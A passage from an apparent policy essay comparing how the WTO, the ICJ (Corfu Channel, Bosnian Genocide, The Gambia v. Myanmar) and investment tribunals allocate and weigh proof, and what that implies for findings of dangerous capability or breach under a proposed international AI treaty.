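The International Court of Justice eases the claimant's task more than the WTO does. Authorities in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, arrested the Guinean businessman Ahmadou Sadio Diallo on 5 November 1995 and later expelled him. Guinea said they had held him continuously for 66 days. Congo said they had released him after two days and rearrested him in January.

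In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that a party must ordinarily prove the facts it alleges, but that this rule is not absolute. A claimant that alleges a public authority denied someone procedural guarantees cannot generally be expected to prove that negative, while an authority that followed the correct procedure can usually produce documents to show it. The Court added that a missing document does not always mean the authority did nothing, because some obligations leave no paperwork and records disappear with time. It concluded that neither side alone bears the burden of proof in such cases.

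The file contained a note committing Diallo to prison on 5 November and another releasing him on 10 January. Congo could produce no evidence that he had been freed and rearrested in between. It relied on a letter he wrote to the government on 30 November that did not mention his detention, but he had been able to write letters from prison. The Court accepted Guinea's claim that he had been detained for 66 days.

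The Court rejected a second claim, that Diallo was back in detention from 14 January, because Guinea had no evidence for this and had earlier given the date as 17 January. It accepted only the period from 25 January, which Congo admitted. It also dismissed, for lack of evidence, an allegation that guards had threatened to kill him. Guinea therefore benefited from the gap in Congo's records only where Guinea already had documents from before and after the gap. In the 2012 compensation judgment, *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, the International Court of Justice again applied the ordinary rule flexibly, because Congo might be better placed to establish certain facts.

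A frontier AI developer resembles Congo in this respect. It holds the model, the training records and its test logs, while an outsider who suspects a dangerous capability may have only a few public results. The analogy is weaker if the developer never ran the relevant test, because it then has no record to produce. A treaty could address this by listing the tests developers must run and the records they must keep. A missing record would then count against the developer, much as a court may infer facts against a party that withholds evidence.

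### Who should have to prove what about AI

Luca Righetti, an AI risk researcher, seeks tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who write about AI policy, want developers to supply affirmative evidence that their models are safe. The two views are compatible, since better tests for danger would also improve the evidence for safety. But they suggest opposite outcomes when the tests are inconclusive, because training would continue if halting it required demonstrating danger and would stop if permission required demonstrating safety.

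There is a good practical case for seeking demonstrations of danger, because governments are unlikely to impose an expensive halt, or sustain it for long, over a company's incomplete paperwork. But requiring such a demonstration rewards developers for staying ignorant, since a developer that runs no demanding tests gives the finder nothing to work with. Miotti and Wasil's approach reverses this incentive, because the developer needs the tests in order to proceed. It also puts the work on the party with the best access to the model. However, it may demand evidence that no developer can provide, and would then amount to a ban without anyone having voted for one.

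Developers currently judge their own models under voluntary policies. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. On 1 September it classed the model as Critical. The August statement would have been enough to stop work under a rule that required proof of safety, but a rule that required proof of danger would not have required any action until September. That delay of several weeks would be much longer for a model whose tests remained inconclusive.

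In a September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards), Anthropic judged that a model had reached one threshold for chemical and biological capability but not a higher one. Anthropic and OpenAI each made the finding itself while also holding the evidence and having a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's admission suggests that this doesn't always lead a company to the convenient conclusion. Still, a rival government would have little reason to accept a finding of "not reached" on the developer's word.

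### A prima facie case against a model

A treaty could combine the two approaches by adapting the WTO's steps. The international body would first have to make a prima facie case that a model has the capability. The developer would then have to rebut it, using evidence that only the developer has, and the decision-makers would weigh the evidence from both sides. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement might have been enough to require a rebuttal. Anthropic's finding on the lower threshold might also have been enough to require Anthropic to show that the model had not reached the higher one.

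How much this would differ from the other two approaches depends on the standard of proof. The Appellate Body defines a prima facie case as one strong enough to win if the respondent says nothing. If a false negative is ten times worse than a false positive, the treaty's threshold should be about 9 per cent. The treaty body could then probably make a prima facie case against almost any frontier model by pointing to its predecessor's abilities, and the developer would have to prove safety nearly every time, as Miotti and Wasil want. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the body would have to do most of the work.

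Drafters could write a presumption into an AI treaty, as the WTO's dispute rules do. The Appellate Body explains that once a complainant proves a violation, those rules presume that it harmed other members, and the violator has to show otherwise. An AI treaty could require a developer to answer when its model reaches a stated score on a named test, or when the developer itself reports that it cannot rule out a capability. Developers might then become less candid. If "cannot rule out" brings an immediate halt, a company's lawyers will remove the phrase from its reports. Requiring developers to report their uncertainty, and giving them a short period to respond before any halt, would reduce this risk but probably not eliminate it.

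To rebut the case, a developer needs only to bring the probability that its model has a capability below the threshold. It does not have to prove that the capability is absent. Developers will rightly object that nobody can prove this, because a failed test may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly, and a better technique next month could reveal what they missed. Suppose the body estimates from its evidence a 30 per cent probability that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the threshold is 9 per cent. The developer runs a trial with a harmless substitute, and the novices fail. If they would fail 95 per cent of the time with a model that lacks the capability and 20 per cent of the time with one that has it, the probability falls to about 8 per cent and training may continue. If the testers made so little effort that the novices would have failed half the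 time even with a capable model, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent, and the developer has not rebutted the case.

The figures are invented, and in practice the difficult one to estimate is how often a capable model would fail. But they show that the developer's task is to defend the quality of its test. The objection would succeed if the threshold were one in a million, because the same developer would then need a result more than 400,000 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, and no trial of novices could provide that.

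The apples case suggests how a developer might organise its rebuttal. The developer could divide the feared outcome into steps and show that the model gives no useful help with at least one step that a novice could not manage alone. It would have to deal with the routes to disaster that the body had supported with evidence, but it would not have to disprove every imaginable route. The comparison is limited because scientists had studied fire blight in apples for years, whereas a new model has no such history and its abilities may change when somebody connects it to better tools. A negative finding about a model should therefore expire when the model or its tools change substantially.

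The developer may reply that the model has the capability but that safeguards prevent its misuse. This is a defence, so by the reasoning of the shirts case the developer should have to prove that the safeguards work. The treaty's drafters would also have to decide whether to allow this defence at all, since someone who steals the model may be able to remove its safeguards.

The developer's government will often want to appeal. At the WTO, a government that loses before a panel can stall by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which still cannot hear cases in 2026. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Under an AI treaty with the same flaw, a government could keep a training run going by appealing, and the run might finish before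 anyone heard the case. To prevent this, a pause would have to remain in force during the appeal.

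## How the International Court of Justice scales proof to gravity

The WTO's rules settle who must produce evidence and in what order, but they leave each panel to decide how strong it must be. At the International Court of Justice, the graver the charge against a state, the more certain the judges must be before they accept it. The judges developed this rule themselves because the Court's Statute, its governing treaty, names no standard of proof. The closest it comes is Article 53, which requires the judges to satisfy themselves that a claim is well founded in fact and law if the other side fails to appear.

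### Certainty without a stated standard

The rule goes back to the Court's first dispute between states, *Corfu Channel* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen sailors loading mines onto Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The Court treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation, and held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state requires a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

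Britain won anyway, on the narrower ground that Albania must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn the ships. The judges had no direct proof that Albania knew, so they relied on inference, which they required to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". That sounds at least as strict as the test Britain had just failed. It is hard to find two levels of proof in the case, although later judges cite it as the source of the gravity rule.

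Half a century later, in *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court still did not say how much certainty it required. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. It claimed self-defence because a missile had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine had damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. It had to prove that Iran was responsible for these attacks. The Court found the evidence about the missile insufficient. The evidence about the mine was stronger, since other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the United States failed to prove self-defence.

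Two of the judges, Rosalyn Higgins and Thomas Buergenthal, criticised the Court for finding the evidence insufficient without stating the standard it had to meet. Higgins accepted that judges generally want more confidence in the evidence when the charge is graver, but thought this principle gave the parties very little guidance. Buergenthal asked whether sufficient evidence had to be preponderant, convincing, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt. The American judges in the survey described earlier put preponderance at 54 per cent and reasonable doubt at 90 per cent on average, so the Court had left a wide range of possible thresholds. A government that doesn't know the standard can't tell how much evidence to collect, and nobody can check whether the judges applied the same standard to both sides.

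The Court was more explicit about the quality of evidence in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had accused Uganda of occupying part of its territory, abusing civilians and looting natural resources. According to *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the judges were cautious about evidence prepared for the litigation and evidence from a single source. They preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge. They gave particular weight to admissions against a party's own interest and to reliable, corroborated reports.

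These rules would suit AI findings too. A finder should be cautious about a safety report that a developer commissions for the hearing. A developer's admission that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability deserves more weight, because it goes against the developer's interests. But the rules don't determine how much good evidence is enough. In the same judgment, the Court cited "credible and persuasive evidence" that Ugandan soldiers had looted Congolese resources, but said only that it was not satisfied that Uganda had taken part in an attack on the Kitona airbase.

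### Looser proof of the amount of damage

The two governments failed to agree on compensation, so the Court returned to the Congo war in 2022. Congo claimed more than $11 billion and blamed Uganda for 180,000 civilian deaths, but could document very few of them. The Court explained that responsibility must be proved to a higher standard than the extent of the damage, for which some flexibility is needed. It concluded that the evidence suggested between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. It awarded a single sum of $225 million for all the harm to people, without setting an amount for each death. Compensation for damage to property and natural resources brought the total to $325 million, less than 3 per cent of the claim.

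The Court made Congo's task easier but then awarded it far less than it asked for. A judge setting compensation can reduce the sum when the evidence is weaker. Judges deciding whether a state committed genocide must answer yes or no, so they can be cautious only by setting a higher standard of proof. An order to pause AI training falls between these cases, because the finder can shorten the pause or limit it to a single run.

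### Two standards in *Bosnian Genocide*

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the state that became Serbia under the 1948 Genocide Convention, over atrocities in the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. Bosnia argued that the standard of proof should be the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty rather than prosecuting a crime. Serbia replied that proof of such a grave charge had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

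The Court came much closer to Serbia's position. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), it divided the claims into two groups:

- For genocide itself, and for related acts such as conspiracy and complicity, the evidence must be "fully conclusive" and the judges "fully convinced". The same standard applies to whether the acts are attributable to the state.
- For failure to prevent or punish genocide, the Court requires "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

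The standard for proving genocide is therefore fixed near the top of the scale, while the standard for proving a failure to prevent or punish it varies with the seriousness of the allegation. The Court did not say how far apart the two standards are. Since few allegations are more serious than letting a genocide happen, the gap may be small.

To show that Serbia committed genocide, Bosnia had to prove three things: that someone had carried out acts listed in the Convention, such as killing members of a protected group; that they had intended to destroy the group, in whole or in part; and that the acts were attributable to Serbia. Bosnia proved many killings across the country, but the Court found the intent conclusively established only for those at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The Court found that this was genocide but did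 not attribute it to Serbia.

The Court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide. Bosnia's complicity claim failed because it could not show conclusively that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. The prevention claim required only that they knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The lower standard of proof for that claim may have helped Bosnia, but Bosnia also had less to prove, and it is unclear from the result which made the difference.

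### The only reasonable inference

People who plan a genocide rarely write down their intent, so judges usually must infer it from what happened. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court accepted that a pattern of conduct could prove intent, provided the pattern "could only point to" that intent. Taken literally, this test would be impossible to satisfy, because a lawyer can always propose another explanation.

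In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court made the test slightly more lenient, explaining that reasonableness had been implicit in its earlier wording. It is necessary and sufficient that genocidal intent is the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the acts. The Court said any stricter reading would make it impossible to reach conclusions by inference. The test is much like the one Pardo and Allen attribute to criminal courts, where any plausible innocent explanation is enough for an acquittal.

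Croatia accused Serbia of genocide during the fighting that followed Croatia's declaration of independence in 1991, and Serbia brought a counter-claim over Croatia's recapture of a Serb-held region in 1995. The Court found that each side's forces had committed killings and other serious crimes, but it dismissed both claims because neither side could meet the standard of proof for genocide. On Croatia's claim, the Court could reasonably infer that the forces who attacked Croats wanted to drive them out of the area rather than destroy them as a group.

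Khan Khalid Adnan, a barrister, argues in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) that the test favours the accused state. He points out that a government accused of atrocities can almost always say that it was fighting terrorists, that it lost control of its soldiers, that the civilian deaths were collateral damage or that its motives were mixed. If judges readily accept such explanations as reasonable, he argues, genocide becomes nearly impossible to prove. He is right about that risk, but an explanation offered by a government's lawyers is reasonable only if it fits the evidence.

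The accused state may also decline to offer an explanation. Myanmar argued in the genocide case brought by The Gambia that it did not have to prove any other reasonable inference, since The Gambia had to prove that there was none. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), published during the hearings, agrees that Myanmar had no such legal burden but distinguishes this from the tactical choice of whether to offer an alternative. A state that offers none is more likely to lose, because the judges are unlikely to construct its defence for it.

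### The standard in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar's Rakhine State. On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked at least thirty security posts there, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes large-scale killings, widespread sexual violence and the destruction of villages, after which more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019. It had suffered no harm itself, but every party to the Genocide Convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state.

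At the hearings in January 2026, both sides accepted that the judges had to be "fully convinced" but disagreed about what the phrase meant. Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, called it the Court's own international standard and said the Court had never adopted proof beyond reasonable doubt, which belongs to criminal trials. Myanmar's lawyers replied that the two standards were comparable. According to Adnan, they said The Gambia avoided the criminal standard "like the plague" because it could not meet it. Sands ended by asking the judges whether they were now "fully convinced" (Courthouse News 2026).

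In paragraph 80 of the judgment, the Court kept its existing wording, which requires "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide and ties the necessary certainty to the seriousness of the allegation. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes that Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to change their approach. He thinks the Court avoided the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" in its earlier genocide cases because it is associated with criminal trials, and that in practice nobody could distinguish that standard from "fully conclusive" evidence. He believes "fully conclusive" evidence would also be needed for war crimes and crimes against humanity, since the Court has never confined the standard to genocide.

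If Milanovic is right, the Court's strictest standard is around 90 per cent on the American judges' scale. That threshold makes sense when a false positive is about nine times as bad as a false negative. No judge has given the standard a number, and the Court may well mean something higher by "fully".

The Gambia did not have to prove every detail to this standard. According to Aceris Law, the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths as supported by the evidence without fixing the total. It could be fully convinced that soldiers had killed Rohingya on a large scale without being sure how many. The Court also rejected some claims. It did not find that Myanmar had imposed living conditions calculated to destroy the Rohingya physically, or that it had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

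Unlike in *Bosnian Genocide*, the judges could not rely on earlier convictions by an international criminal tribunal. Daily Sabah's *No exceptions to 'never again'*, an opinion article, points out that they had to assess the witness testimony, satellite images and investigators' reports for themselves. They accepted much of what UN investigators had found and drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had withheld information, but they did not shift the burden of proof.

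### How the Court inferred intent

The Court first decided that the roughly 815,000 Rohingya in northern Rakhine were a substantial part of the group. It then looked for evidence that Myanmar had intended to destroy that part. It did not require a rigid or uniform pattern of conduct. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) arranges the relevant factors under four headings:

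- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forcible displacement
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and people, and the organised resettlement of others on their land
- acts that "violate the foundations" of the group, namely sexual violence and attacks on children
- the systematic nature and the scale of what the forces did

Several of these, such as driving people from their homes, are not genocidal acts under the Convention. But Akin explains that they can still show what the soldiers were trying to achieve when they killed people, and killing is a genocidal act under the Convention.

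Myanmar offered three other explanations: that it meant to defeat an insurgency, to drive the Rohingya out, or to punish them collectively. The Court found that none of these reasonably accounted for the evidence as a whole. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports the Court's view that the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what collective punishment could explain.

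The Court also held that a government can intend genocide while pursuing other aims. A man who poisons his uncle to inherit a house still intends to kill him. Proving that he wanted the house doesn't help his defence, whereas evidence that he mistook the poison for medicine would. Similarly, an army may intend to destroy a minority in order to take its land. The rival explanation that the army wanted only the land, and would have been content for the minority to live somewhere else, would exclude genocide.

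Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. He observes that the judges agreed on this but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He would have courts ask whether the evidence supports each alternative inference and whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent. This seems clearly better than asking only whether an alternative sounds reasonable. It also partly answers Adnan's complaint, because mixed motives alone would no longer be a defence.

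### The dissent

The six dissenting judges thought the majority had failed to exclude reasonable alternatives. According to Akin, they also accused the majority of diluting the standard of proof by adding up contextual material. The disagreement was mainly about what the facts implied. According to Daily Sabah's summary of his commentary, Milanovic thinks it raises the question of whether genocide is the only reasonable inference from the evidence, even if all of the evidence is true.

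Whether adding up such material dilutes the standard depends on how well each factor distinguishes genocide from other explanations. Akin counts nine factors. If the judges begin with even odds between an aim to destroy the Rohingya and an aim to expel them, and each factor is twice as likely to appear if the aim was destruction, one factor raises the probability of genocide to only 67 per cent. If all nine are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁹, or 512, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. The majority would then be right to find genocide even though each piece of evidence is weak on its own.

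But if a campaign of expulsion would have produced the nine factors just as readily, the odds stay even no matter how many the judges list. The factors may also overlap. Hate speech, discriminatory laws and earlier operations could all reflect one policy, and a judge who counts them separately counts the same evidence several times. If the nine factors carry only as much weight as three independent ones, the probability is about 89 per cent, close to what American judges mean by proof beyond reasonable doubt.

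The dissenters' objection is most persuasive about the contextual factors. Discriminatory laws, burnt villages and the resettlement of the land are roughly what one would expect if the government wanted the Rohingya gone. Attacks on children and on people already fleeing towards Bangladesh fit that aim less well, since an army that wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them as they go. But it might do so to frighten others into leaving or to deter them from coming back. The majority's conclusion holds only if that explanation is unreasonable given the scale of the violence, and judges can reasonably disagree about this.

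The meaning of "destroy" may have mattered as much as the standard of proof. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, the Court had tied genocide to the physical or biological destruction of a group. According to Aceris Law, the Court explained in the Myanmar case that a group can be destroyed without the death or biological destruction of its members, although the perpetrators must still commit acts listed in the Convention. Under this broader definition, more of the evidence supports a finding of genocide, and the aim of permanently uprooting a community is harder to distinguish from the aim of destroying it. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, complain that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and doubt that it will strengthen the Convention's protection. If they are right, the Court made genocide easier to establish by changing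 what a claimant must prove, while leaving the required certainty as it was.

Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair because the judges were not unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). The objection fails legally because the Court decides by majority. Still, it is somewhat odd to call an inference the only reasonable one when six of fifteen judges thought another was available. The Court's answer has to be that each judge applies the test individually, and that nine found no other inference reasonable.

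The voting rule decided the outcome. If the Court had required a two-thirds majority, The Gambia would have needed ten votes, and its genocide claim would have failed on the same evidence and the same standard of proof. An expert body that acts only by consensus will be stricter than the ICJ even if it uses the same wording, so anyone who copies that wording into an AI treaty should also consider how the body making the findings will vote.

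### Whether the gravity rule applies to a trigger finding

The Court required certainty in *Corfu Channel* because of the gravity of the charge, and in *Bosnian Genocide* because of the seriousness of the allegation. A trigger finding is not an accusation against anyone, so the Court's gravity rule, as worded, does not cover it.

A developer might answer that the gravity of a finding should include its consequences, and that a halt could cost it billions of dollars. The Congo case is some evidence against this, because the Court relaxed its standard even though more than $11 billion was at stake. The comparison is imperfect because the Court had already found Uganda at fault, while a developer whose model meets a trigger may have broken no rules. This difference is a fair reason to compensate developers for mistaken pauses, but a weaker reason to require near-certainty before any pause, since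 that would protect the developer by leaving everyone else exposed to the model.

Borrowing the ICJ's standard could be very harmful. Suppose tests suggest an 80 per cent probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and missing it would be ten times as bad as pausing needlessly. A fact-finder who required 90 per cent would let training continue, even though the expected harm from continuing is forty times that from pausing.

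The only-reasonable-inference test would suit trigger findings even less. An alarming test result nearly always has some possible harmless explanation. For example, the questions may have been in the model's training data, or the testers may have marked its answers generously. A developer could defeat the finding with one explanation that the finder thought reasonable, even if it was much less likely than the dangerous one.

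Breach findings are closer to the Court's cases. A body that finds a government secretly trained a prohibited model is accusing it of deceiving the other parties, and the accusation may be false. The Court's sliding formula for the duties to prevent and punish would be a sensible starting point, because breaches vary so much in seriousness. A late report shouldn't need the same proof as a hidden data centre. The same body could still apply a lower standard to trigger findings, as the Court applied different standards to different claims in *Bosnian Genocide*.

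A finding about the model will be hard to separate from an accusation against the developer when the main evidence of a capability is a gap in the developer's records. If the finder concludes that the model is probably dangerous because the test logs are missing, people will take this as an accusation of concealment. The finder should therefore state that it has not decided why the logs are missing, and leave that question to separate proceedings with a stricter standard of proof.

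The case for strict proof is strongest when a breach could lead to the use of force. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would permit sabotage and military strikes on "credible evidence" of a violation. In *Oil Platforms*, the matching serial numbers were surely credible evidence, but the United States still failed to prove that Iran had laid the mine. The drafters could reply that a missed violation would be much worse under their treaty, because a state secretly building superintelligence is far more dangerous than one laying mines. But a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a false positive would also be much worse, and nobody has a good estimate of how bad either error would be.

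## Inferring hidden facts from indirect evidence

A strict standard of proof is hardest to meet when the accused party controls the evidence. One government can rarely send investigators into another's territory, and an investor who pays a bribe rarely leaves a written record of it. International judges and arbitrators have therefore had to decide when they may infer a hidden fact from indirect evidence, and what they may infer when one side refuses to disclose its documents. Evaluators would face the same problem if an AI developer refused to let them test its model.

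### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The main rule comes from the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain could not prove directly that Albania had known about the minefield in its waters. Because a state with exclusive control over a place also controls most of the evidence about it, the Court allowed the injured state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It held that Albania's control over those waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof, but that a controlling state may have to give an explanation and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing.

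The Court relied on two sets of facts, one of which was Albania's behaviour. The Albanian government had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when its coastal guns fired towards two British cruisers. Both sides agreed that the mines had been laid only recently. In November, Albania sent the United Nations two telegrams protesting about British ships in its waters, but the first did not mention the minefield and the second did not object to anyone having laid it. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not investigate them.

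The other set of facts concerned what lookouts on the coast could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts tested whether lookouts could have noticed them, using a blacked-out ship 27 metres long on a moonless night. Observers at a monastery where Albania said it had kept a lookout post clearly saw the ship, and they heard its motor at 1,800 metres. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

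Each set of facts counts against an excuse that the other leaves open. Sleeping lookouts would not explain the telegrams. Nor would it explain how alert lookouts missed two hours of minelaying if the government had learned of the mines only in November and kept quiet out of embarrassment. The Court also kept its conclusion narrow, inferring that Albania knew about the mines but saying that whoever laid them remained unknown.

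In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could ever establish one state's responsibility to another. He thought such evidence too weak for a finding that affected a state's honour. But if courts followed him, a state could escape responsibility for almost anything it did out of sight.

In the same case, the Court asked Britain for the Royal Navy's orders for the October passage, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' conduct supported. It had other evidence about that conduct, so it had less need to guess what the orders contained.

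### Myanmar's refusal to co-operate

The International Court of Justice returned to the problem in paragraphs 128 to 131 of its 2026 judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. According to Akin, the Court drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the information, had denied investigators access, or had failed to investigate matters within its own knowledge. Aceris Law adds that the Court did this only for matters largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge, and that Myanmar did not have to disprove genocide. Such matters include what soldiers did in a village closed to outsiders, but not the number of refugees in Bangladesh, whom other people could count.

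The Court can draw inferences more freely and still require "fully conclusive" evidence. Suppose a man says that his neighbour keeps a tiger in the garden, but has no photograph. The missing photograph counts heavily against him if he can see the whole garden from his window, but hardly at all if the neighbour has built a high wall. Similarly, the Court can hold missing evidence less heavily against a claimant when the other side has blocked access to it, and still insist that the remaining evidence be fully convincing.

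The neighbour's refusal to let an animal inspector in would be further evidence that there is a tiger, but its weight depends on how many people without tigers would also refuse. Reasoning from a refusal is more dangerous, because a judge who dislikes the refusal may treat it as a confession.

The Court was careful about such inferences when it came to the death toll in Myanmar. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that, at the January hearings, a lawyer for The Gambia accused the military of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing. She said that some experts put the number of deaths at more than twice the UN estimate of 10,000. The Court did not adopt the higher figure. It did find that Myanmar had breached the Court's 2020 order to preserve evidence, but that breach did not depend on what the lost evidence would have shown.

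### Red flags in *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan*

Arbitrators face a similar problem when an investor or a government alleges bribery. *Duty and Power to Address Corruption* (2024), by the Swiss law firm LALIVE, explains that people hide corruption well and that a finding of corruption usually ends the investor's claim. Arbitrators therefore have reason to accept indirect proof when evidence is hard to get, but also to be careful with it because of the consequences for the investor.

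The tribunal in *EDF v. Romania* (2009) took the stricter approach. EDF, a British company with duty-free shops at Romanian airports, alleged that officials had asked it for a bribe of $2.5 million. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" because the accusation was serious and involved people at the top of the government. It excluded EDF's audio recording and found the remaining evidence far from sufficient.

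Four years later, in *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013), a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, inferred bribery without any direct evidence of a bribe. Metal-Tech, an Israeli company, had brought the claim after its joint venture to process molybdenum in Uzbekistan collapsed. Evidence at the hearing showed that the company had paid consultants more than $4 million. According to IISD's *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2018), the tribunal found the payments suspicious and used its own powers to order more evidence from the company.

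Lawyers use the term red flag for a circumstance that suggests hidden wrongdoing without proving it. This case had many:

- The fees came to nearly 20 per cent of the cost of the project, and were more than the cash Metal-Tech itself had initially put in.
- The consultants had no relevant qualifications or technical expertise, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes, and the timing of the payments bore no relation to any services.
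- Metal-Tech sent money to accounts in Switzerland and the British Virgin Islands.
- One consultant was a government official whose duties included vetting candidates to run ministries, and another was the Prime Minister's brother, according to a presentation by the arbitration lawyer Khvalei (2017).

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. A fee might be large because it depended on success, and a politician's brother might be good at business. The panel therefore asked Metal-Tech what the consultants had done. The company replied, among other things, that they were lobbyists. Wolters Kluwer's *Proving Corruption in Arbitration* points out that real lobbying would have left documents, and Metal-Tech had none to show. There was no evidence of how, when or where anyone had bribed an official. The panel nevertheless found corruption and dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction,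 because the investment treaty protected only investments made in accordance with Uzbek law.

The lack of documents was probably the most important evidence. People who earn $4 million honestly normally leave some trace of their work, such as letters, reports or a calendar of meetings. Metal-Tech also had every reason to produce any such records it had, since its whole claim depended on whether the money was earned honestly.

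### Whether red flags lower the standard

Commentators disagree about whether the panel reversed the burden of proof. IISD reads the order for more evidence as a reversal. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2014) reports that the panel said it did not need presumptions or rules about the burden, because the red flags came from Metal-Tech's own evidence. The second account seems more accurate. As at the WTO, a duty to answer differs from the burden of persuasion, and the evidence here was not balanced enough for that burden to matter.

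Khvalei goes further in an article for the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration bulletin, arguing that red flags can justify presuming a deal unlawful and requiring the accused party to produce evidence to the contrary. His list includes doing business in a country or sector prone to corruption. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it applies equally to every honest company there. A tribunal that relied on it too heavily would make those companies prove their innocence because of what their competitors do.

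Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of contracts in a sector are corrupt, and that a certain group of red flags appears in 80 per cent of corrupt contracts and 40 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100 contracts, 16 corrupt ones and 32 honest ones will have these red flags. A contract with these red flags therefore has only a one in three chance of being corrupt, and a tribunal that presumed corruption from the red flags alone would be wrong twice as often as it was right.

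Now suppose the tribunal asks for records of the consultants' work. If 90 per cent of the corrupt companies and 10 per cent of the honest ones cannot produce any, about 14 corrupt companies and 3 honest ones remain. The probability of corruption rises to 82 per cent, above 73 per cent, the average figure American judges gave for "clear and convincing" evidence. The tribunal has used the red flags to decide what to ask for and has treated the failure to produce it as evidence, without lowering the standard of proof.

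The choice of standard still matters, because 82 per cent would not satisfy a tribunal that required proof beyond reasonable doubt. An article in the arbitration magazine *Thirdly* argues against requiring that standard, since these disputes concern civil liability and it might encourage corruption. The article favours the balance of probabilities, combined with indirect evidence and adverse inferences. This seems right for most commercial cases, although LALIVE's point about the consequences is a good reason to want more than 51 per cent.

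*EDF* and *Metal-Tech* are easier to reconcile than their reputations suggest, because the accusers had different access to evidence. EDF accused officials of asking its own people for money, so it was well placed to supply evidence of those conversations. In *Metal-Tech*, Uzbekistan accused the company of making secret payments, and the company held the records. A tribunal could apply the same standard of proof in both cases and still expect more direct evidence from EDF than from Uzbekistan.

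### Red flags that failed, and a fraud that arbitrators missed

In *Unión Fenosa Gas v. Egypt* (2018), Egypt argued that a Spanish company had obtained its gas contract corruptly, citing indirect evidence, including the company's dealings with a local businessman. The tribunal was willing to consider such evidence but did not find corruption proved, and it awarded the company about $2 billion. Foreign companies often hire well-connected local people for honest reasons, so an accuser usually needs evidence that the person did no real work or passed money on.

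Arbitrators can also miss a fraud. In 2010 a small offshore company, Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), agreed with Nigeria to build a gas-processing plant, but nobody built it. P&ID claimed the profits it would have made over twenty years. In 2017 a tribunal chaired by Lord Hoffmann, the judge who compared the lioness with the Alsatian, awarded it $6.6 billion, which interest later increased to about $11 billion.

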